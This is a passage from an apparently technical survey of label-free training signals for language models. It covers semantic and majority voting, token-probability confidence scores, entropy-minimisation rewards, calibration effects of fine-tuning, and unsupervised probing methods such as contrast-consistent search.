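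$$S(a_j)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(e_j,e_k)$$

*C* is the largest cluster, and *e*_j is the vector for answer *j*. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they are less similar. Suppose three summaries remain, with similarities of 0.9 between X and Y, 0.8 between X and Z, and 0.6 between Y and Z. The scores are 0.57 for X, 0.50 for Y and 0.47 for Z, so X becomes the chosen answer and Z the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on such pairs.

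Jiang and colleagues compared semantic voting with self-judging, in which the model scores its own answers as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four translation sets and two summarization sets. Three of the 36 combinations of model and dataset were unusable because the starting model produced no valid answers. On automatic measures of meaning, semantic voting beat self-judging in 31 of the remaining 33. Self-judging left the model below its starting score in 21 combinations, while semantic voting never did.

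Some of the self-judging failures were severe. On news summaries, self-judging cut Llama 8B's score from 45.5 to 1.7, while semantic voting left it at 45.5. Qwen 7B's score on the same task fell from 33.9 to 16.3 with self-judging and rose to 42.6 with semantic voting. Building the pairs with semantic voting took 0.1% to 5% of the time that the methods based on self-evaluation needed.

Small models are poor judges, so this comparison shows self-judging at its weakest, and a strong separate judge might well have beaten semantic voting. No people rated the outputs. With Llama 3B, semantic voting lost on most tasks to another baseline, which preferred the answers the model was most confident in.

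Jiang and colleagues checked that the direction of the labels mattered by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair and training again. In nearly all cases, the model ended up worse than it started. The original labels therefore carried information about quality, and the gains didn't come merely from further training.

They reward closeness to a typical answer. This helps a weak model, whose unusual answers are often bad. But an excellent summary that includes a point missing from the other 63 gets a low score for being different, and could even become the rejected answer.

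### When the majority is right

The simplest case has two possible answers, one of them correct. Wang and colleagues split the error of a vote into two parts in this setting. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or that answer may be right but lose the vote because of an unlucky sample. If the model is correct with probability ρ on each of *m* samples, the chance that the vote misses the model's most probable answer is at most

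$$e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac12\right)^2}$$

The chance that the majority is wrong shrinks quickly with more samples. For ρ = 0.6 and 65 samples, the formula gives an upper limit of 27%, and the actual chance is about 5%. If ρ is 0.4, the same calculation applies to the wrong answer, so the vote picks it about 95% of the time, even though a single sample would be wrong only 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can in general detect this case without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks exactly like a decisive correct one.

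With more than two possible answers, the correct one doesn't need half the votes. It only has to be more frequent than each of the wrong answers, so the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. Consider two questions on which the model is correct 30% of the time. On one, its errors scatter over 14 wrong answers with 5% each. On the other, it reaches the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and the remaining 30% scatters. The table shows how often the correct answer wins the vote outright:

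| Errors | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 52% | over 99% |
| One shared error at 40% | 27% | 15% |

Drawing more samples corrects the vote when the model's wrong answers differ from one another, but makes it worse when they agree. With many samples, the winning answer gets about 30% of the votes on the question where it is right and about 40% on the question where it is usually wrong, so a developer who trusts larger vote shares would trust the wrong answer more. Requiring at least half the votes would exclude both questions.

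Errors coincide more often when a question has few possible answers. A wrong calculation can produce any number, but a multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers. In *GLaPE*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2024) sampled ten answers per question from GPT-3.5 and measured the average vote share of the majority answer. On GSM8K, the share was 82% when the majority answer was correct and 49% when it was wrong. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the shares were 95% and 91%, so a large majority there is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

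### Hard questions on which voting backfires

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B each answered all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, at least 64 times. A 64-answer vote was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna used most of the questions to test predictions registered in advance, and the results on those questions were similar.

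Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, even though voting lowered accuracy on many questions. This can happen because voting pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0 or 100%. If the correct answer has a probability of 20% and a wrong answer is more common, voting lowers accuracy by 20 points, whereas a correct answer that leads with 45% gains 55 points. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many smaller losses. The count of harmed questions also includes those the model almost never answered correctly, where accuracy could fall only slightly.

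A labeller needs to know whether the majority answer is correct, and here the vote share was of little use:

| Share of votes for the top answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: top answer correct | Llama: questions | Llama: top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Applying the half-the-votes threshold to these figures keeps 142 of Qwen's 198 questions. The majority answer is right on 38% of those, compared with 37% of all 198. For Llama, the threshold raises label accuracy from 31% to 32%. This filter worked well on MATH, but here it would have discarded at least a quarter of the questions for almost no improvement.

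Bahuguna also tested whether a signal that takes little compute could show which questions to vote on. One rule took eight samples and accepted their majority answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise used the full 64-sample vote. Qwen scored 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% with the full vote on every question. The rule saved about a third of the samples but didn't avoid the bad votes.

A similar rule used the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions over four samples. It did no better, scoring 31.8% on the 151 test questions, the same as a single answer. This seems to be because Qwen's answers averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which stated the chosen option, so the average entropy mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

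Measuring confidence only at the answer letter didn't help either. The model was typically just as confident in samples that disagreed with the majority, with odds of at least 780 million to one in favour of the stated option. Across all questions, 82% of correct samples had a very large margin at that token, compared with 76% of wrong ones. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference between correct and wrong samples for the same question, which is the comparison a preference label requires. Bahuguna thinks the option is usually determined before the model writes the letter.

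The study covers two small models on one benchmark, and Llama was barely better than random guessing. Bahuguna tried three models that reason at length, but had too small a budget to finish those tests. The majority-reward results in *TTRL* are at least compatible with these findings. Training on GPQA changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, far less than on most of the maths sets.

### Rewording the question and asking other models

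An error that depends on a prompt's exact wording should lose its majority when the wording changes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the wrong answer, 36, received 70% of GPT-3.5's votes under one prompt. Averaged over all the prompts that led to each answer, 36 received 46.7% of the votes and the correct answer, 31, received 87.5%.

The GLaPE method uses these averages to score prompts. It minimises the sum of two penalties, one for moving a prompt's score away from its own vote share and one for giving different scores to prompts that produce the same answer. With equal weight on both, a score moves *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way from the prompt's own vote share to the average, where *n* is the number of prompts with that answer. The misleading prompt's score fell from 70 to 50.

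GLaPE ranks prompts, but a developer could rank answers in the same way, by their average vote share over several wordings. Using several wordings raised the rank correlation between a prompt's score and its accuracy from 0.33 to 0.67 on MATH, but only from 0.14 to 0.18 on StrategyQA, where the votes were least informative to begin with.

Training experiments are less encouraging. Co-Reward bases its reward on agreement across different versions of the same input. Wang and colleagues compared it with the ordinary majority reward on five models and six benchmarks. Co-Reward did better in 2 of the 30 combinations, worse in 23 and the same in 5. Both of the better results were on a multiple-choice maths set.

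Pooling votes from several models helps if their errors differ. Suppose two models each give the correct answer 30% of the time. One gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and the other gives that answer only 10% of the time. When their votes are pooled, the correct answer wins with 30% to the wrong answer's 25%. If both models give the same wrong answer 40% of the time, it still wins after pooling. The judges in the panels Kohli tested shared many of the same mistakes, and models that answer questions may do so too.

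A 2026 study by Zhang et al. (a different group from the GLaPE team), which Bahuguna discusses, suggests that both problems persist in much stronger models. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten finance questions correctly. When the researchers changed the inputs without changing their meaning, 60% of all errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1 across the versions, and most of those were identical in every version. The two models shared such stable errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Rewording and pooling can therefore catch some wrong majorities, but both may miss a large share of the errors a strong model still makes.

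Other methods try to limit the damage when the majority is wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* treats a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions, and adds negative labels that rule out answers without identifying the right one. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close, though a large majority for a wrong answer still produces a nearly full update. Their method matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of the 30 combinations.

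*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes with every round. It uses an external tool to check answers before the vote becomes a label. In the running example, a program that repeats the arithmetic could overturn 42 even if all eight samples agreed on it.

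## Ranking answers by the model's token probabilities

Token probabilities can score any answer, including a summary or program that can't easily be compared by majority vote, and the model already computes them as it writes. To get a confidence score, researchers either take the probability the model gave to the text it wrote, or show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of "true" or "yes".

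### Writing an answer and calling it true

Suppose a model answers a quiz question with "Sinclair Lewis won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930". The probability of that exact sentence may be only 0.2, because the model could also have written "Sinclair Lewis" or "It was Lewis". If the same model is asked whether the sentence is correct, it may give "yes" a probability of 0.9.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the second quantity in 2022 and called it P(True). It is the probability the model gives to "true" when the prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and the options true and false. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ask for "Yes" or "No" and rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, as with a judge's verdict tokens. This takes one extra token per answer.

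The rescaling can make the score much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, rescaling the raw probability of "Yes" raised the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.773.

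We can also combine two P(True) values into a soft label. Suppose the model gives answer A a P(True) of 0.9 and a conflicting answer B a P(True) of 0.6. These probabilities can't both be right, since they add up to more than 1. But if we treat them as independent and assume that exactly one answer is correct, the probability that it is A is 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 0.86.

### Scores computed from the answer itself

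The other family of scores doesn't require asking the model a second question. For an answer of *T* tokens, let *p*_t be the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary *V* at position *t*, and let *y*_t be the token it wrote there.

**Sequence probability** is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

It rewards text that the model was likely to write word for word.

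**Mean log-probability** takes the logarithm of that product and divides it by the length:

$$\bar\ell(y\mid x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

The score is higher for text whose typical token was probable. Some papers call it trajectory-level entropy because its expected value over sampled answers is closely related to an entropy.

**Token entropy** uses the whole distribution at each position and ignores which token the model drew:

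$$\bar H=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Low entropy means that the model had few plausible continuations, so training methods use −*H̄* as the reward.

**Self-certainty** measures how far each distribution is from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution *U*:

$$\text{SC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

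It rewards positions at which the model has ruled out most of the vocabulary.

Entropy and self-certainty both measure a model's confidence, but they can rank two distributions differently. For example, a model with a three-token vocabulary might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in one case, and 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001 in another. The first case has lower entropy (0.39 versus 0.51), which indicates more confidence, but also lower self-certainty (0.93 versus 1.82), which indicates less. The measures disagree because entropy weights each token by its probability, so the 0.001 token barely affects it, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so one very unlikely token raises it sharply.

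In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare these scores with probability disparity, the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They point out that entropy, self-certainty and disparity don't depend on which token the model samples. If it samples a token with a probability of 0.05, the mean log-probability drops immediately, while the other three scores change only if that token changes the distributions that follow.

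### The length problem

Compare an answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, with an answer of eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.93:

| | Four tokens at 0.90 | Eight tokens at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.656 | 0.560 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.105 | −0.073 |

The short answer wins by sequence probability and the long one by mean log-probability. Nothing in either calculation depends on which answer is correct.

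The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every extra token, which puts answers that show their working at a serious disadvantage. A 300-token solution with a probability of 0.99 per token has a total probability of 0.049, lower than the 0.078 of a five-token guess at 0.60 per token.

Dividing by the length removes that disadvantage, but padding can then raise an answer's score. If the four-token answer continues with eight tokens of filler at 0.99 each, its mean log-probability rises from −0.105 to −0.042, and it overtakes the eight-token answer even though it is no better than before. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tried both scores as training rewards, and answers became shorter with the product and longer with the mean.

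The problem mostly goes away when the possible answers form a short list, as in multiple choice. Xie and colleagues then divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all valid options:

$$\hat c(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal Y}P(y'\mid x)}$$

If each option is a single token, length doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options also corrects for probability that the model gave to other ways of starting its reply. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC from 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.788. GLM-4-9B's AUROC barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.826. The method doesn't work for open-ended text, because nobody can list, for example, all valid summaries of a post.

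### Training with confidence as the only reward

In 2025 several teams used such scores as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, samples several answers to each question and scores each by its self-certainty. GRPO then normalises the scores for each question, as it does for votes in *TTRL*.

This normalisation discards the size of the differences. Self-certainties of 20.1, 20.0 and 19.9 get the same GRPO scores as 22, 20 and 18: 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A vote gives no signal when all the answers agree, but self-certainty almost always gives one, even if the differences are trivial.

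The team trained on MATH's 7,500 training problems without their answers. For comparison, they trained copies with the same algorithm and a reward for correct final answers. Each cell in this table gives the percent accuracy before training, after training on gold answers, and after training on self-certainty. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and in CRUXEval-O the model must give the output of a short program.

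| Model | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 74.7 / 71.1 | 9.0 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 5.6 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 32.8 / 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 / 82.6 / 79.2 | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 / 82.9 / 87.3 | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 / 91.7 / 92.3 | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0 |
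| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.8 / 71.4 / 72.3 | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6 | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.1 / 71.0 / 71.0 | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5 |

On the two maths sets, self-certainty, a reward that needs no answer key, scored within four points of gold answers for every model and sometimes did better.

Part of the gains over the starting models comes from learning to reply in the right format rather than from getting better at maths. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. It can't have learned school arithmetic from scratch in one short run, so much of its rise from 0.2% to 71.1% must come from learning the format. Qwen2.5-7B started below the 3-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, which suggests a similar problem. Llama and OLMo, which had already gone through instruction training, gained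 only 2 to 7 points on maths.

The paper also claims that its method transfers better from maths to code than training on gold answers does. With 3 billion parameters, the model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, against 8.5% with gold answers, but the advantage disappeared at 7 and 14 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model's score also depended on the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference copy. It fell from 15.3% with a penalty of 0.005 to 9.0% with 0.0001 and 8.1% with no penalty. MATH scores varied by only two points over the same range, so a developer who tuned the penalty on maths could easily have missed the transfer to code.

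Intuitor also needs a model that can already do the task to some extent. Training did not raise the base version of Llama-3.2-3B above near-zero accuracy on MATH. The original training setup failed at the very start with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, which needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 samples per question.

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced RENT, a method that uses negative token entropy as the reward. They tested it on six instruction-trained models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, using five benchmarks. For every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained the models on the test questions, without the answers.

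A model can gain points on these benchmarks by putting its final answer where the grading program reads it. To check for this, the team also trained models with a reward for correct formatting alone. The entropy reward did better in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but its median advantage was only 1.8 percentage points. The largest was 11.4 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

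The team also trained the same Qwen model with random rewards. Its average over the five benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards, 55.5% with self-certainty and 57.7% with entropy. Random rewards, which carry no information, therefore produced about a third as much gain as entropy. In the Intuitor experiments, however, random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B.

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, provide the comparison with gold answers. They studied three ways to make a model's distributions more concentrated:

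- EM-FT trains the model directly to lower the token entropy of its own unlabelled outputs.
- EM-RL uses negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning. One version computes it from the full distributions, the other from the log-probability of the text that the model wrote.
- EM-INF leaves the model's parameters alone and lowers entropy while the model writes.

Agarwal et al. report that, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL did as well as or better than GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that used 60,000 labelled examples. With EM-INF, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. EM-INF does not change the model's weights, so the improvement must come from ability that ordinary sampling leaves unused.

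*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented in 2026, provides a more extreme example of the same point, reporting gains in maths, logic and coding from about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example. The experiments include a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained from scratch on carefully decontaminated data, so the gains are unlikely to come from memorised benchmark answers. A single example also can't teach a model mathematics. Training apparently raised the probability of tokens that were already likely, and for these models those tokens were often correct.

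### Results from 2026

In newer experiments, these methods fall further behind gold labels. Jin and colleagues moved from maths to programming, where matching answers are hard to count without test cases. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 competition problems, using self-certainty, token entropy, mean log-probability or probability disparity as the reward. The comparison model was rewarded for programs that passed the test cases.

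Accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 16.6% after 30 steps of training with token entropy as the reward, and 15.1% after 50 steps with mean log-probability. The model trained with test cases scored 15.4% after 100 steps. By then the confidence-trained models had stopped improving, and the one trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. A developer without test cases would not have known when to stop training. When Jin and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the test-case model scored 17.9% at step 80, against 14.7% for the best confidence reward.

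Results from the two lines of work also differ on whether confidence helps as a warm-up. In the Intuitor experiments, one pass over MATH with self-certainty followed by one with gold answers gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with gold answers. On code, Jin and colleagues found that a model trained with self-certainty for 50 steps before switching to test cases reached 15.1%, about the same as one trained with test cases throughout. The warm-up may still reduce the number of labels needed, even if it doesn't raise the final score.

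In September 2026, *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared gold labels with label-free methods on hard maths problems, using a larger and newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. With gold labels for every problem, the model averaged 46.7% over six maths benchmarks. The best label-free method, a majority vote, averaged 42.7%, so entropy, sequence probability and self-certainty must all have trailed gold labels by at least four points.

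The same team tested an entropy reward, which favours confident answers, on the business problem of assigning credit limits to loan applicants. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 500 labelled cases set the reference score of 100. Adding 1,000 unlabelled cases with an entropy reward lowered the score to 97. Two methods that first used the labelled cases to filter the unlabelled ones for reliability scored 111 and 114.

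### Why a probable answer can be wrong

**An answer's probability is split among its possible wordings.** Suppose a model writes the correct answer in five different ways, each with a probability of 0.14, and a wrong answer in one way, with a probability of 0.30. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.70, but a score based on the exact text ranks the wrong answer first. EMPO, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning, and it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on maths benchmarks. P(True) partly avoids it too, because the model evaluates what the answer claims, however it is worded.

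**Common phrases score high.** Names, numbers and unusual terms make an answer informative, but they are often the tokens with the lowest probabilities. "The meeting has moved to later this week" will usually have a higher mean log-probability than a summary that gives the day and time. Stock phrases raise the average, and so does repetition, because a sentence that has appeared twice is easy to predict the third time. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* notes that low entropy often accompanies repetitive loops. Rewarding low entropy can therefore push a weak model into them.

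**The final answer looks certain after almost any reasoning.** Each token probability depends on all the text before it, including any mistakes. If a chain of reasoning in the running example ends with "so the total is 40", the model will write 40 as its final answer with a probability close to 1. That number mostly measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. The probability that matters more is the one averaged over all the reasoning *z* that the model might have produced:

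$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$$

Here *a* is a final answer, and the vote share estimates this quantity. In the running example, the answer tokens in all eight samples may have probabilities near 1, even though the estimated probability of 42 is only 0.625.

Bahuguna's measurements on GPQA fit this account, since the models' confidence in the answer letter was about the same whether or not a sample agreed with the majority. Prabhudesai and colleagues report results that seem to conflict with it. They found that confidence correlated most with accuracy in the last few tokens of the answer and correlated little in the early tokens.

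Both findings can be true. The model may be confident and usually right on easy questions, and less confident and more often wrong on hard ones. Confidence would then correlate with accuracy across a benchmark, even if it couldn't pick out the right answer among several to the same question. Prabhudesai and colleagues also show accuracy and confidence rising together during training, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Training on confidence raises confidence by design, so the two would rise together if accuracy improved for any reason.

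### Confidence between questions and within a question

An AUROC computed over a benchmark has the same limitation. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. It gives every answer to the easy question a confidence of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.3. The AUROC over the 20 answers is high, at 0.90, but these confidences can't be used to rank two answers to the same question, which are the only pairs that a preference label compares.

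Direct evidence on answers to the same question is scarce. *ExTra* (2026) compared 21 measures for predicting which partial solutions to hard problems were most likely to lead to a correct answer if the model continued from there. Across 600 partial solutions, the best predictor was the mean token entropy so far, even though some of the other measures used the correct answer. Lower entropy went with a higher likelihood of success, as expected, but the correlation within each problem was weak (−0.229, *p* = 0.002), accounting for only about 5% of the variation.

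Training may still work with a signal this weak, but any single label based on it is unreliable. A developer who samples eight answers per prompt and pairs the most confident with the least confident should expect many pairs in which the chosen answer is no better than the rejected one.

### Calibration and how training changes it

Confidence also has to be calibrated to serve as a soft label or a filter. Xie and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven tasks. They used option probabilities for the classification tasks and the yes-or-no question for GSM8K and trivia. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average error ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, and the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. The models' confidence therefore helped separate correct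 answers from wrong ones but was a poor estimate of accuracy. It was close to 0 on the groups with low accuracy and jumped to nearly 1 above some threshold.

They then trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning had the model imitate correct outputs, GRPO rewarded correct ones, and DPO used preference pairs. The table shows averages over the seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
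|---|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning left the model well calibrated. GRPO and DPO did not fix the overconfidence of the released model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Both lowered the calibration error slightly, mainly because accuracy rose towards the inflated confidence. DPO can also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only DPO reduced the AUROC, most clearly on GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. These results do not support Xie and colleagues' broader conclusion that both methods degraded the model's confidence.

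Raising the temperature can lower the calibration error, but it can't reverse a drop in AUROC because it leaves the order of the yes-or-no scores unchanged.

The methods differ because they optimise different things. Suppose "yes" is the correct verdict on 70% of a set of questions the model cannot tell apart. Imitation has its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. In reinforcement learning, "yes" gets an average reward of 0.7 and "no" gets 0.3, so without a penalty the best policy always outputs "yes". With a reference policy that gives each verdict a probability of 0.5 and a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best policy makes "yes" *e*⁴ (about 55) times as likely as "no", which gives "yes" a probability of 0.98. DPO has a similar tendency, because its loss on a hard label keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens.

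Xie and colleagues show the effect with a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. For the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search from 25.0% to 30.6%, so only about 6% of its confidence scores lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so about 82% of scores lay in that range. A threshold on the released model's confidence would therefore give a developer little control over the trade-off between the number of labels and their quality.

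The repair used an answer key. For the maths and trivia tasks, the model wrote its own solutions and the team kept the correct ones for training. A developer with no ground truth therefore can't use this method, though one with labels for a related task might try it. The training data also covered the same seven tasks as the evaluation, and Xie and colleagues warn that confidence may be unreliable on questions unlike those in training.

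Results differ on whether training a model on its own confidence makes that confidence better or worse at separating correct from wrong answers. In the Intuitor experiments on MATH500, self-certainty separated them better after training on self-certainty than after training on gold answers. Jin and colleagues found the reverse on code. By step 105, training on any of the four scores had raised confidence for correct and wrong programs alike, and the two groups overlapped more than in the model trained with test cases. The difference may be due to the task or to how far training had gone, since the code models were already deteriorating by that point. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends calibration and outside evaluation for such rewards, even when neither contributes to the reward.

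### Access to the probabilities

Many commercial interfaces return few token probabilities or none, a limitation that Xie and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Sequence probability and mean log-probability require only the probability of each token that the model wrote. P(True) requires two probabilities at one position, and a list of the 20 most likely tokens will usually contain at least one of them. Token entropy requires the full distribution, although the most likely tokens contribute most of the entropy. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so 20 probabilities out of many thousands are almost useless for computing it. When an interface returns only text, a developer can still ask the yes-or-no question used for P(True) many times and count the replies, but this takes many more calls.

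## Labels from hidden activations and from consistency across a dataset

Judges, votes and confidence scores label one question at a time, while other methods look for labels that are consistent across many questions. Some of these methods use the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes before the model outputs next-token probabilities. Activations may hold information that doesn't appear in the output, so a model that writes a false statement could still represent the truth internally.

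### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known method of this kind. For each yes-or-no question, the developer writes one text that answers "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one that answers "No" (*x*⁻). To get a preference label, the developer can use the question "Is answer A better than answer B?"

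The model reads both texts, and the developer records its activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the final word. CCS removes this by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A probe, which is a small classifier on top of the activations, then gives each text a probability *p* of being true. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the probe, to minimise this loss:

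$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p(x_i^+)-\big(1-p(x_i^-)\big)\Big]^2+\min\big\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\big\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term gets smaller as the lower of the two probabilities approaches zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

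Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels gave 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's output range means "true", because a probe that labels every true statement false can have an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the gold labels and reported the better one. A developer who picked the wrong reading would invert every preference label, though a handful of gold labels should be enough to avoid this.

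### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS's loss is not specific to truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words, by giving *x*⁺ a probability of 1 and *x*⁻ a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one is always zero, so the loss is zero.

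The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so the team also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many probes perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

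In another experiment, Alice's opinion was only implicit. The example answers in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give, while the others answered correctly. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

Burns suggested in a separate essay that a model has few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. These beliefs would pass the same consistency tests.

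*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offered a more technical reply. CCS's normalisation removes the most salient difference between the texts, but the next most salient one may not be knowledge either. Cluster-norm therefore clusters the activations and normalises each cluster separately, which should remove a distractor such as "Banana". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried it on a smaller scale and still considered the problem hard to overcome.

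### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. It doesn't use activations. To score the label *y*_i of example *x*_i, it puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt and reads the probability of *y*_i. The mutual predictability of a dataset *D* is the sum of the logarithms:

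$$\mathcal P(D)=\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

This sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule. Giving every example the same label also makes them easy to predict, so ICM subtracts a count of contradictions:

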